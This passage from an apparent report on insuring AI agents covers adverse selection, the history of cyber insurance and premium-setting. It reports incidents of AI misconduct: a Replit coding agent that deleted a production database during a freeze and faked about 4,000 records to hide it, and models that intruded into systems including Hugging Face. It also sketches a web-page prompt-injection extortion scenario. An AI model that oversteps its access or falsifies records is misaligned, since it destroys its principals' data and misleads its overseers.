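| Discount for a precaution | The model version, the agent's permissions and the rules for human approval when the policy starts |
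| Monitoring | Changes to those settings during the year, and how heavily the firm uses its agents |
| Condition of cover | Test results or a certificate, and when they expire |
| Refusal to pay | Logs of what the agent did and who approved it |

A retention requires the least information, but ordinary retentions are too small to have much effect on a large risk. With a $1 million retention, the $1 million checks would save the firm only $30,000 a year. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a retention is simply an absence of insurance and should not count as a remedy. Trout finds this misleading, because people's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to their cover, and even a small deductible can change it a lot. Such an effect is more plausible for a small business than for a company with a finance department that calculates these savings.

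Retentions and shared losses also encourage different precautions. Suppose the firm could install a shut-off switch that reduced the damage from $100 million to $60 million. With a $40 million retention, it would pay $40 million with or without the switch. If it instead bore 40 per cent of every loss, the switch would cut its share from $40 million to $24 million. Agents can do more damage the longer they run, so sharing losses is a better way to get firms to stop them quickly.

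To offer a discount, the insurer needs to know that a precaution works. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two voice agents that give financial advice and look alike from outside, though only one has robust output filters and human oversight. It recommends asking how many attacks get past an agent's safeguards in a standard test, since a firm with weak safeguards can still truthfully say it has them. Insurers may also be too trusting. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in another only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants, but the report doubts that these factors explain the whole difference.

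A yearly inspection soon goes out of date. A deployer might give an agent read-only access in January and let it make payments in March, or expand from a small trial to full use, so that the agent handles far more transactions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) therefore proposes estimating losses from traces (step-by-step records of what an agent does), how the firm uses the agent, and what the firm's customers stand to lose. An insurer with access to traces could see that an agent had started making payments. But traces may contain clients' private data, so some firms will refuse to share them.

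An insurer can refuse to cover accidents that happen after a firm drops a required precaution. This can work as well as a discount because the insurer needs to investigate only the firms that make claims. Shavell points out that such an exclusion gives the firm the right incentive even if nobody verifies the precaution beforehand. In the example, dropping the checks would save the firm $1 million but expose it to $10 million a year in uninsured losses.

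This remedy works only if the insurer can find out what happened, and an agent's account may be false. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a freeze on changes and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. An insurer should therefore require logs that the agent cannot edit. Records of human approval show that someone clicked a button, but not that the person read the request. If a clerk approved 400 payments in an hour, the insurer could reasonably argue that nobody reviewed them.

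If an insurer refuses a liability claim because the policyholder skipped a precaution, this can also hurt the victim, who had no control over that choice. A rule that the insurer must pay victims first, like Britain's for self-driving cars, reduces this problem.

### Why safe firms leave

Even if no firm changed its behaviour after buying cover, the insurer would still have to worry about who buys. Suppose half of all deployers are safe, with expected losses of $20,000 a year, and half are risky, with expected losses of $60,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge everyone the average, $40,000. Suppose also that uninsured losses are so disruptive that every firm would pay up to one and a half times its expected losses for full cover. A safe firm would then pay at most $30,000, so the safe firms leave. The insurer is left with only risky customers and must charge $60,000 to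 break even. The safe firms go without cover that they value at $30,000 and that would cost only $20,000 to provide. The risky firms don't gain from this, because they pay the full cost of their own cover.

If only one firm in five were risky, the average expected loss would be $28,000, and safe firms would stay insured at the common premium.

George Akerlof described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), mainly using the example of used cars, where the seller knows the car's quality and the buyer doesn't. In his example, each car is worth 50 per cent more to buyers than to its owner, but none sell. At any price *p*, owners offer only cars worth *p* or less to them. These cars are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 3*p*/4 to buyers, so buyers won't pay *p*. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying health insurance. As the premium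 rose, healthier applicants dropped out, which raised the average cost of insuring the rest.

The market can also shrink without disappearing. If deployers' expected losses were spread evenly between zero and $60,000, a premium of $30,000 would drive away every firm whose expected losses were below $20,000. The remaining firms' expected losses would average $40,000, so the premium would rise and more firms would leave. The premium would settle at $45,000, with half the firms uninsured.

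The recent AI exclusions are consistent with this theory, and CSIS sees them as confirming it. But insurers would also withdraw from a risk that could hit thousands of customers at once, even if they knew as much about the risk as their customers did. A better test would be whether firms that buy more AI cover have more accidents, but there have been too few claims to find out.

### Menus of policies

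In Akerlof's model of insurance, insurers compete only on price. Hendren (2020), in his Harvard lecture slides *Adverse Selection*, presents this as the main criticism of the model, because real insurers can also vary how much they cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that insurers can offer different levels of coverage to make customers reveal their risk through the policy they choose.

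Suppose each deployer could lose $1 million, and the chance of that loss is 2 per cent for safe firms and 6 per cent for risky ones. The insurer offers full cover for $60,000, or a policy with a $600,000 retention for $8,000. The $8,000 price is 2 per cent of the remaining $400,000, so the policy breaks even only if no risky firms buy it.

| Choice | Cost to a safe firm | Cost to a risky firm |
|---|---|---|
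| Full cover | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $600,000 retention | $8,000 + $18,000 = $26,000 | $8,000 + $54,000 = $62,000 |
| No cover | $30,000 | $90,000 |

As before, each dollar of expected uninsured loss counts as a cost of $1.50. A safe firm chooses the large retention because it probably won't have to pay it. A risky firm is three times as likely to have to pay it, so it prefers full cover. The insurer can therefore tell the firms apart by the policies they choose, without inspecting them.

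The retention must be large enough to discourage risky firms from choosing the policy. If it were $500,000 with a premium of $10,000, a risky firm's expected cost would be $55,000 and it would switch to this policy. The insurer would then collect $10,000 from a customer with $30,000 of expected claims.

Under this arrangement, the presence of risky firms costs each safe firm $6,000, because safe firms could have full cover for $20,000 if the insurer could identify them. Risky firms gain nothing from this. Rothschild and Stiglitz observe that if risky customers admitted they were risky, others would be better off and nobody would be worse off. A trustworthy test of an agent's safety could therefore benefit safe deployers even if it prevented no accidents, because they could buy full cover at a fair price.

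Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that sometimes no set of policies is stable. If only one deployer in ten were risky, an insurer could sell everyone full cover for $24,000, which safe firms would prefer to the large retention. But a rival could offer a policy with a $100,000 retention for $20,000. That policy would cost a safe firm $23,000 and a risky one $29,000, so only the safe firms would switch, leaving the first insurer with risky customers who each pay $24,000 and cost it $60,000. It would have to withdraw its policy, and the cycle could start again.

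The menu also requires insurers to know what other cover a customer has. Stiglitz and his co-authors note in a later paper that the 1976 model assumed insurers knew about all of a customer's insurance purchases. Without that knowledge, a risky deployer could pay $8,000 for the large-retention policy, insure the $600,000 retention elsewhere at the safe rate for $12,000, and have full cover for $20,000. AI insurers should worry about this because a deployer's older cyber or liability policy may cover the same loss without mentioning AI. Overlapping cover would also weaken a retention meant to encourage care.

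### What developers, deployers and users know

Developers usually know far more about their models than insurers do, because they run the safety tests, see the failures, and decide what to release. But developers can miss incidents too. Anthropic did not discover its models' April 2026 intrusion until July. If it had renewed a policy in May, neither side would have known about the intrusion, so there would have been no adverse selection over it, although only Anthropic could have looked for it. An insurer could make this problem worse by raising premiums for every incident a developer reports, because a developer could avoid the increases by not searching its records.

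Deployers often know less than their vendors. A clinic that buys scheduling software may not know which company's model it runs on, or when the vendor switches to another. Suppose a safe deployer pays $20,000 for a one-year policy that starts on 1 January. On 1 June the vendor updates the model without telling anyone, and the deployer's expected losses rise to $60,000 a year. The insurer should now expect to pay about $43,000 for the year, even though the deployer hid nothing and took no less care than before.

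Ordinary remedies do little about a silent update. A larger retention would make the deployer bear more of any loss, but the vendor decides how carefully to test the update. The policy could require the deployer to report every change of model, but the deployer can't report changes it doesn't know about. Some deployers could agree to keep using one version until the insurer had tested the next, though they might then miss safety improvements. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers form partnerships with model and cloud providers, which could supply data on policyholders' AI use. A provider could also warn the insurer before an update, which would help more than asking about updates on the deployer's application form.

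There are too many users to inspect individually. Trout cites work by Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue, who found that insurers rarely make much effort to reduce small, frequent product accidents when they cover consumers directly. Consumers differ too much and can't supply the information insurers need. Car insurance offers a partial solution. In a US study that Trout cites, safer drivers tended to accept monitoring for a possible discount, and they drove more safely once monitored. An insurer could similarly offer a discount to users who shared their agents' logs. Those who refused might have something to hide, or they might only be protecting their clients' privacy.

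A vendor could also include cover in every subscription. Users would then not choose insurance separately, so risky users could not buy more of it than others. But if everyone paid the same price, users would get no reward for being careful. The vendor would have to limit the risk, for example by preventing agents from making large payments without approval.

### Optimistic developers and cautious buyers

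Adverse selection depends on buyers knowing their own risk. A developer that badly underestimates its risk may refuse cover at a fair price, and Trout expects the AI industry to have many such developers. He bases this partly on the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's highest bidder to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In a race to build powerful agents, the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

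Suppose releasing a new agent early would earn a developer $30 million a year and cause $50 million in expected harm, for which it would be liable. Five developers estimate the harm at $20 million, $35 million, $50 million, $65 million and $80 million. Their average estimate is correct, but only the developer with the lowest estimate expects to profit, so only it releases the agent. An insurer with an accurate estimate would charge at least $50 million for full cover, which this developer declines because it expects to lose only $20 million.

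Insurers can make the same mistake. If five of them quoted premiums based on those five estimates, the developer would buy from the one that quoted $20 million. Trout expects insurers to do better than young technology companies because they have long experience of catastrophic risks, and their dislike of uncertain risks may protect them from underpricing. He accepts that the lack of accident data is a problem for insurers too. They can quickly correct their estimates of common accidents from experience, but they could underprice a rare disaster for decades before finding out.

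Caution can also reverse adverse selection. Trout cites research on natural disasters in which people who bought more insurance also tended to take more precautions, apparently because they worried more. Suppose safe firms would pay up to $30,000 for full cover, while risky firms wrongly believe that their expected losses are $10,000 and would pay no more than $15,000. An insurer could charge $20,000 and attract only the safe firms. The market would be profitable and stable, but the firms most likely to hurt someone would be uninsured. Victims might therefore prefer ordinary adverse selection, because the risky firms would at least have insurance.

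It is unclear which pattern will dominate in AI insurance. The Geneva Association found that more than two-thirds of the corporate insurance buyers it surveyed would pay at least 10 per cent more for explicit generative AI cover, but the survey doesn't show whether the willing buyers were careful or had good reason to worry. Ge and Zhu suggest that insurance could certify a company's quality, which would give safe companies another reason to buy it. Insurance would be a weak sign of quality, however, if insurers covered anyone who asked.

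### Cover that attracts attackers and claimants

Insurance can change the behaviour of people who are not party to the contract, which economists call third-party moral hazard. Trout gives the example of kidnap insurance. A kidnapper who knows that someone is insured can be more confident of a large ransom, so buying the insurance may make a person a more attractive target. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning kidnap insurance reduced kidnappings, though Trout notes that insurers have worked hard to limit the problem where the insurance is legal.

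AI agents give criminals new ways to extort money from a company. Suppose an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make a company's agent lock the company's files, and then demand money to release them. Each attempt costs $50,000, and one in ten succeeds. If an uninsured company could pay at most $300,000, the attacker would expect to collect $30,000 per attempt, so the attack wouldn't be worthwhile. If the company had $1 million of extortion cover, the expected payment would rise to $100,000, and the attack would be worthwhile. A retention would give the company more reason to protect itself, but the insurer's money would still attract the attacker.

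Liability cover can also attract claimants. A lawyer may not spend $200,000 on experts to examine an agent if the deployer has few assets, but may take the case if the deployer has a $5 million policy. Some of the extra claims will be valid, and liability insurance is meant to pay those. Others will be weak claims that an insurer settles because a trial would cost more.

Kidnap policies commonly require customers to keep their cover secret so that criminals don't learn of it. Secrecy would be harder for AI insurers because part of what they sell is reassurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expresses the hope that being insurable will become a mark of confidence in an AI system. A deployer could still publish its agents' safety certificate and keep its policy limit private.

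## What happened when insurers tried to price cyber risk?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance. Its first sellers also had few past losses to learn from and had to judge customers' computer systems from the outside. Insurers now have more than two decades of experience with it, and people who disagree about AI insurance draw opposite lessons from that experience.

### From breach lawsuits to a separate market

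In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal information. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, trace the cyber insurance industry back to this law. Once people learned of breaches they began to sue, and companies wanted insurance to cover the cost. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

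The law also let insurers count data breaches. Companies could keep most other incidents secret, so the first cyber policies covered little except breaches, as Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

Some companies tried to claim on their older policies instead, as AI deployers do now. Sony asked its general liability insurers to defend it against lawsuits over the 2011 theft of PlayStation customers' data. A New York trial judge ruled against Sony in 2014 because hackers, not Sony, had disclosed the data. That year ISO, which later wrote the generative AI exclusions, introduced data breach exclusions for general liability policies. In 2019 Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to start stating in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. Silent cover gradually gave way to separate cyber policies and to endorsements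 that add a little cyber cover to other policies.

The US government hoped that cyber insurance would make computers safer, and in October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to help the market grow. Officials and insurers expected underwriters to learn from claims which security tools worked, then offer discounts for using them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their requirements every year, while a new regulation might take many years to pass. Supporters of AI insurance hope for much the same today.

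### Questionnaires, scans and borrowed prices

Underwriters relied mainly on questionnaires about whether an applicant encrypted its data, installed software updates regularly and had a plan for responding to an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a truthful answer can still mislead, since a company may encrypt its data badly or forget to protect some old accounts. Romanosky notes that the questionnaires also revealed little about the security of an applicant's suppliers, although many breaches begin there.

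Applicants also gave wrong answers. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated when it applied that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Travelers said the company had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company without cover for the attack.

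Newer insurers such as Coalition and At-Bay also scan applicants' systems from the internet. These scans can find an exposed login page or outdated server software without relying on the applicant's word, but they can't show whether staff share passwords or whether the backups work. Many insurers still depend on questionnaires because, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, brokers and clients push for quick, unintrusive assessments. An insurer that demands a closer inspection than its rivals do may lose the customer before it can carry one out.

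The best evidence on early pricing comes from documents that insurers had to file with state regulators. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, draws on more than 180 filings from 2007 to 2017, mostly from New York, Pennsylvania and California. They included 69 sets of coverage terms, 44 security questionnaires and 96 rate schedules, which set out how to calculate a premium. The researchers sorted the contents by theme until new documents stopped adding themes. They found every kind of covered loss within five policies and every kind of exclusion within 13. Insurers largely agreed on what to cover, but their pricing methods ranged from crude to fairly elaborate.

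The simplest method was to charge every small business the same premium. One insurer assumed a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, an expected loss of $99.60 a year. It charged a premium of $153, which left 35 per cent for costs and profit.

A second method started with the customer's size. One schedule charged $7,000 for $1 million of cover if the customer had assets between $100 million and $250 million. Raising the cover to $10 million multiplied the price by 4.786. Medical businesses then paid 1.2 times the result and accountants 0.85 times. For $10 million of cover, a hospital group of that size would have paid about $40,200 and an accounting firm about $28,500, regardless of how well either protected its data.

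The third method adjusted the premium for security. A California insurer asked whether the applicant had a written security policy and whether it reviewed that policy every year. The insurer multiplied the premium by between 0.8 and 0.9 if both answers were yes, and by between 1.1 and 1.2 if both were no. The hospital's $40,200 premium would then fall anywhere from about $32,000 to $48,000. That is a substantial incentive to write and review a policy, but the hospital could earn the discount even if none of its staff followed the policy.

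Insurers told regulators openly where their numbers came from. One used ten years of claims against fiduciaries, people who manage money for others, to estimate the trend in cyber losses. Another had studied its main competitors' rates, which Romanosky and colleagues describe as relying on someone else's guess.

This copying also limits what outsiders can learn from prices. Woods, Moore and Simpson's *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* used the filings of 26 insurers to estimate the size of cyber losses, on the reasoning that premiums reflect expected losses. This is sensible when loss data are scarce, but if insurers copied each other, the 26 filings contain far fewer than 26 independent estimates.

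### The loss record

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims divided by its premiums. Trout gives 40 to 60 per cent as a typical target. A ratio above 90 per cent suggests that the insurer charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40 per cent suggests that it may have charged too much. The table gives approximate figures for US cyber insurance. The premiums include policies from foreign insurers, while the loss ratios mostly cover domestic insurers.

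| Year | Loss ratio | Total premiums | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | Not given | WannaCry and NotPetya attacks |
| 2019 | 44.6% | $3.4 billion | Ransomware claims begin to surge |
| 2020 | 66.9% | $4.1 billion | Pandemic, more ransomware |
| 2022 | 40–50% | $9.7 billion | Prices peak |
| 2024 | 48.7% | $9.1 billion | CrowdStrike outage |
| 2025 | 53% | $9.5 billion | Prices fall while claims rise |

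In 2017, the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread between computers around the world, causing insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Because the loss ratio stayed low that year and premiums remained stable until 2019, Trout concludes that insurers had priced in such events.

The arithmetic does not support this for NotPetya. US cyber premiums were $2.4 billion in 2016, according to Ayers, and about $3.4 billion in 2019. A 32.4 per cent loss ratio in 2017 therefore implies claims of roughly $1 billion at most. Most of NotPetya's $3 billion must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers in other countries. The low ratio shows that cyber insurers largely avoided NotPetya's losses, but it is little evidence of whether they had charged enough for the risk.

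Trout has better evidence from the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies. Between 2015 and 2017, only about one in 20 had a loss ratio above 100 per cent. Even the worst affected rarely exceeded 130 per cent and usually recovered within a year or two.

Then ransomware arrived, locking victims' files until they paid. Ayers reports that loss ratios at the 20 largest insurers ranged from 24.2 to 114.1 per cent in 2020. Insurers responded by raising prices by 15 to 50 per cent from late 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that many customers' premiums eventually doubled or tripled. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, shows that total premiums rose by 61 per cent in 2021 and 48 per cent in 2022. Domestic insurers had fewer policies in force in 2022 than in 2020, so most of the growth must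 have come from higher prices rather than new customers.

The price rises brought insurers' loss ratios down. *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* reports the broker Aon's finding that insurers had "stemmed the tide" by 2021. The American Academy of Actuaries puts the average loss ratio between 40 and 50 per cent from 2022 to 2024.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, which grounded thousands of flights. Trout cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, and early reports that insurance prices did not rise much afterwards. Insurers seem to have absorbed the cost, although businesses could repair most of the computers within days.

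Insurers have since been cutting prices while claims rise. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, reports that claims at domestic insurers rose by 20 per cent in 2025, to 56,323. Prices fell in early 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. Total premiums grew only modestly, and Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) attributes that growth to the insurer Beazley moving business from an offshore company to the United States. Third-party claims are also up by about 30 per cent. These take longer to settle, so the current loss ratio may understate what insurers will finally pay.

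The threat has grown in the meantime. Hinton cites an estimate that the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about ten hours. Prices have fallen anyway because insurers have plenty of capital and are competing for customers. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that continued underpricing could end in a sharp correction like the one in 2021. An AI developer's or deployer's premium might likewise rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its safety.

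### Ransomware or the pandemic?

Schwarcz and Wolff treat the losses of 2019 and 2020 as evidence that insurers could not model cyber risk. Criminals change tactics as targets improve their defences, so last year's claims can be a poor guide to next year's.

Trout blames the pandemic for the surge. Companies sent their staff home before their IT departments were ready, and criminals exploited public fear by faking official health advice. Life insurers, which plan for pandemics, came through fairly well, while cyber insurers had not realised that a pandemic could affect them. Trout concludes that insurers can price risks they have thought of, even uncertain ones, but fail badly when they overlook a risk. Reinsurance News reports that the rating agency AM Best also links the surge to weak security during remote working.

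The timing does not fit Trout's explanation perfectly, because the loss ratio had already risen from 32.4 per cent in 2017 to 44.6 per cent in 2019, before any lockdown. But that level was still comfortable for insurers, and the largest jump came in 2020.

Trout also argues that loss ratios and premiums have returned to their pre-pandemic levels. Loss ratios did fall, but total premiums in 2024 were more than twice those of 2020. A loss ratio also falls when prices rise, even if claims stay the same. Domestic premiums averaged about $685 per policy in 2020 and $1,620 in 2024. Multiplying these averages by the loss ratios gives claims of roughly $460 and $790 per policy. The comparison is rough because the mix of policies changed, but if the pandemic had caused a temporary surge, claims per policy should have fallen afterwards. It seems more likely that ransomware stayed expensive and insurers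 raised prices to match.

The pandemic probably made insurers' losses worse in 2020. Either way, insurers didn't foresee the losses but recovered quickly, because most policies last a year and claims are common enough to reveal a mistake.

### A good average can hide bad prices

The loss ratio for the whole market does not show whether insurers charged each customer the right price. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 million, and the other half have a 3 per cent chance. If the insurer charges everyone $40,000, it expects to pay out half of its premiums. If it charges the safer customers $20,000 and the riskier ones $60,000, it also expects to pay out half. Both approaches are profitable, but only under the second does a risky customer save $40,000 a year by becoming safe.

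Trout accepts this distinction and defends only the pricing of the market as a whole. Schwarcz and Wolff mainly criticize the pricing of individual firms, which most insurers still base on revenue and industry. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The filings that Romanosky and colleagues collected show that some insurers did adjust prices for security, but the insurers had little evidence that the discounts matched the risk.

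An individual insurer cannot easily tell from its own results whether its prices are right. The NAIC's 2024 loss ratios for the 20 largest groups range from 9 per cent at Beazley to 96 per cent at Starr. Hinton reports that Starr's ratio was under 4 per cent in 2025. Its customers are very unlikely to have become that much safer in a year. A few large claims, or revised estimates of old ones, can change a loss ratio more than any difference in how well an insurer chooses and prices its customers. This also makes the evidence on scanning hard to interpret. At-Bay's loss ratio was 73 per cent in 2025, well above average, but bad luck or low prices could explain that as easily as poor scans.

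### What changed security

Multi-factor authentication is the strongest evidence of insurers' influence. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making it standard across industry. Insurers can have this effect without accurate prices, by refusing applicants who don't use it. The number of US cyber policies fell by 6.8 per cent in 2021, which is consistent with insurers turning customers away, though higher prices must also have put some off. It is hard to say how much credit insurers deserve, because regulators and software companies were promoting multi-factor authentication at the same time.

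Insurers have probably done more to limit damage after a break-in than to prevent one. The NAIC reports that average ransom payments by Aon's US clients fell by 77 per cent in 2024, and attributes this to better security and negotiation. But the number of claims at domestic insurers rose by almost 40 per cent that year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

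Insurers also had trouble learning which precautions to require. In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) told a US government advisory council that after 20 years, experts still could not objectively determine which security controls were most effective.

In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Clients that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were almost six times less likely to suffer an incident. Multi-factor authentication was linked to a much smaller reduction, and only when a company used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. These are correlations, and a company that hardens its systems probably takes many other precautions too. But they suggest that multi-factor authentication, the control insurers demanded most insistently,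 may not have been the most useful.

Investigations of actual breaches should have given insurers better evidence and lessons to spread, but their duty to defend policyholders gave them a reason not to write those lessons down. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. This arrangement helps keep the investigators' findings confidential if customers sue. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, so even insurers' own claims files may not show what failed. Lawyers had more reason for caution after 2020, when a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs its investigators' report on a breach.

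Congress eventually decided not to wait for insurers, and in 2022 it passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that Congress could have done this 20 years earlier, and that governments should require reports of AI incidents now.

### War, state-backed attacks and Merck

NotPetya also led to a long dispute about who pays when a government causes the damage. NotPetya spread in June 2017 through updates to Ukrainian accounting software, and the American and British governments later attributed it to the Russian military. The program disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck claimed on its property insurance, which covered damage to computers and data. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike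 action" by a government.

New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, first at trial and then on appeal in 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a company supplying accounting software did not qualify. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court ruled. Merck won largely because the insurers had written the exclusion for conventional war and had not updated it. The same kind of argument could decide the dispute over whether a sorting machine's "pass" counts as generative AI.

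Insurers rewrote their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its members that from the end of March 2023 their standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Policies also had to set out how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible. Deciding this can be difficult because attackers hide their identity and governments may take months to name a culprit, if they ever do. A victim could therefore wait a long time to learn whether it was covered.

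Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and strictly limit how much cover they sell. Trout acknowledges that such exclusions and limits help to explain the market's profits. Loss ratios are good partly because customers bear the losses that insurers don't cover. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the NAIC puts the insured share of global cyber losses at only about 1 per cent. Nobody can measure total losses precisely, but FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, agrees that most damage from malicious attacks is uninsured.

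### How AI harms differ

Sharkey and Abraham expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. That may be slow, since CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. AI insurers may have an advantage because many AI harms are accidents, and past accidents should predict future accidents better than past attacks predict future attacks. Attackers look for ways around new defences, but the hospital's purchasing agent was not reacting to anything the hospital had done when it mistook an order for a duplicate.

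Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that this will help much, because AI systems change so quickly that records of old errors soon lose their value. They make an exception for narrow, established uses, where insurers already sell performance guarantees. They also think insurers could build good models of self-driving car crashes, which happen often enough to provide data and are hard to hide.

Agents can also cause incidents that resemble both accidents and attacks. No criminal directed the models that broke into Hugging Face, but they looked for a way in much as a hacker would. Insurers will find such incidents hard to predict for some of the same reasons that hacking is, since a more capable model may find routes that earlier models missed. Criminals can also manipulate agents, and their methods will change as defences improve.

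AI losses will also be harder to track than cyber losses. Most US cyber premiums now come from standalone policies, so an insurer can have one specialist team handle them, and regulators can publish a loss ratio for the whole market. Claims over AI mistakes fall under many kinds of policy, so different departments will handle them, and a claim won't be counted as an AI loss unless someone records that AI was involved.

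## How can a premium be set when there is little loss history?

Insurers normally price cover from past claims, but most cannot tell which of their claims involved AI. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI now ranks second in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of business risks, yet is not among the top 20 categories in claims data. Allianz says AI losses are undercounted because the claims are scattered across different kinds of policy and because staff use AI tools without approval, so nobody records what the tools contributed to a mistake. Michael Daum, who runs Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the counts would also be low if AI losses were rare so far.

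Insurers can calculate a premium without past claims. They need an estimate of the likely loss and some allowance for the estimate being wrong.

### From expected loss to premium

The basic formula is

premium = (expected loss + charge for uncertainty) ÷ (1 − share for expenses and profit).

For example, one of the deployers whose agents order from suppliers has a 2 per cent chance each year of a $500,000 loss, so its expected annual loss is $10,000. If the insurer adds $2,000 for uncertainty and needs 30 per cent of the premium for expenses and profit, the premium is $12,000 divided by 0.7, or about $17,100. That is 1.7 per cent of a $1 million policy limit. The insurer would expect a loss ratio of 58 per cent, near the top of the usual range.

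The insurer needs the extra $2,000 because the 2 per cent is a guess. If it thinks 1 per cent and 3 per cent are equally likely, the average is still 2 per cent and the expected loss doesn't change. But an insurer with 1,000 such customers has $12 million a year for claims, and it will pay about $5 million if the true chance is 1 per cent and $15 million if it is 3 per cent. Selling more policies averages out bad luck but makes this problem worse, because a mistake in the rate affects every policy. With 10,000 customers, the $3 million shortfall becomes $30 million.

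Trout expects uncertainty to push premiums up in a new market, and competition for customers and their claims data to push them down. Insurers usually sell policies with low coverage limits at first and wait to see what losses occur. This strategy suits the ordering agents because an insurer could soon correct its price. With 1,000 customers, it would see about ten claims in the first year if each customer's true chance of a claim were 1 per cent, and about 30 if it were 3 per cent.

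### What a clean record proves

A deployer with no accidents will ask for a discount. If its yearly chance of a loss is *p*, the chance of seeing no losses in *n* comparable, independent years of operation is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* years without a loss, an insurer can be reasonably confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/*n*.

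An agent-year is one deployer's agent running for one year. After 100 agent-years without a loss, the yearly chance of one could still be 3 per cent. At that rate the expected loss is $15,000, and the premium, with the same $2,000 charge, is about $24,300. Ruling out a chance above 2 per cent with the same confidence would take 150 agent-years without a loss, and ruling out a chance above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000.

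After nuclear power plants had run for 500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, some people wrongly treated 1 in 500 as an upper limit on the yearly chance of one per reactor. In *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, the economist William Wood, a former analyst for the US nuclear regulator, calculates that if the chance were 1 in 300, there would still be a 19 per cent probability of 500 clean years. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 167.

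A profitable record can be just as weak a basis for setting a premium as a record with no losses. McClure's *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* covers the US pools that insured nuclear plants against damage to the plants themselves. Between 1959 and the end of 1971, the pools earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses and related expenses, a loss ratio of about 32 per cent. By then many of their policies had combined limits of $100 million, so one accident could have cost more than twice the premiums they had earned in 13 years.

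An AI agent's years of operation also don't stay comparable for long. When a vendor releases a new model, some causes of loss change, such as how the model reads an invoice, while the spending cap and the staff who approve orders stay the same. An insurer might, as a rough rule, count years on the old version at half weight. The 100 clean agent-years then count as 50, and the bound goes back up from 3 to 6 per cent. Ge and Zhu expect uncertainty about AI systems to shrink as people learn more about them, and suggest adjusting premiums to match. With frequent releases, the uncertainty may shrink for a few months and then jump again.

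An insurer with many customers can collect agent-years quickly. A thousand deployers, each running one agent, produce 100 agent-years in about five weeks. But if they all run the same model, every agent could have the same undetected flaw, so those years are not independent tests.

Few deployers will have enough experience for an insurer to price them on their own record. Actuaries therefore combine the firm's record with that of similar firms:

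estimated rate = *Z* × the firm's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × the rate for its class, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

The weight *Z* grows with the firm's experience, *n*. The constant *k* is small if firms in the class differ a lot, because a firm's own record is then more informative. For example, *k* might be 150 agent-years and the class loss rate 2 per cent.

| Deployer's record | Weight on its own record | Estimated yearly chance | Premium |
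|---|---|---|---|
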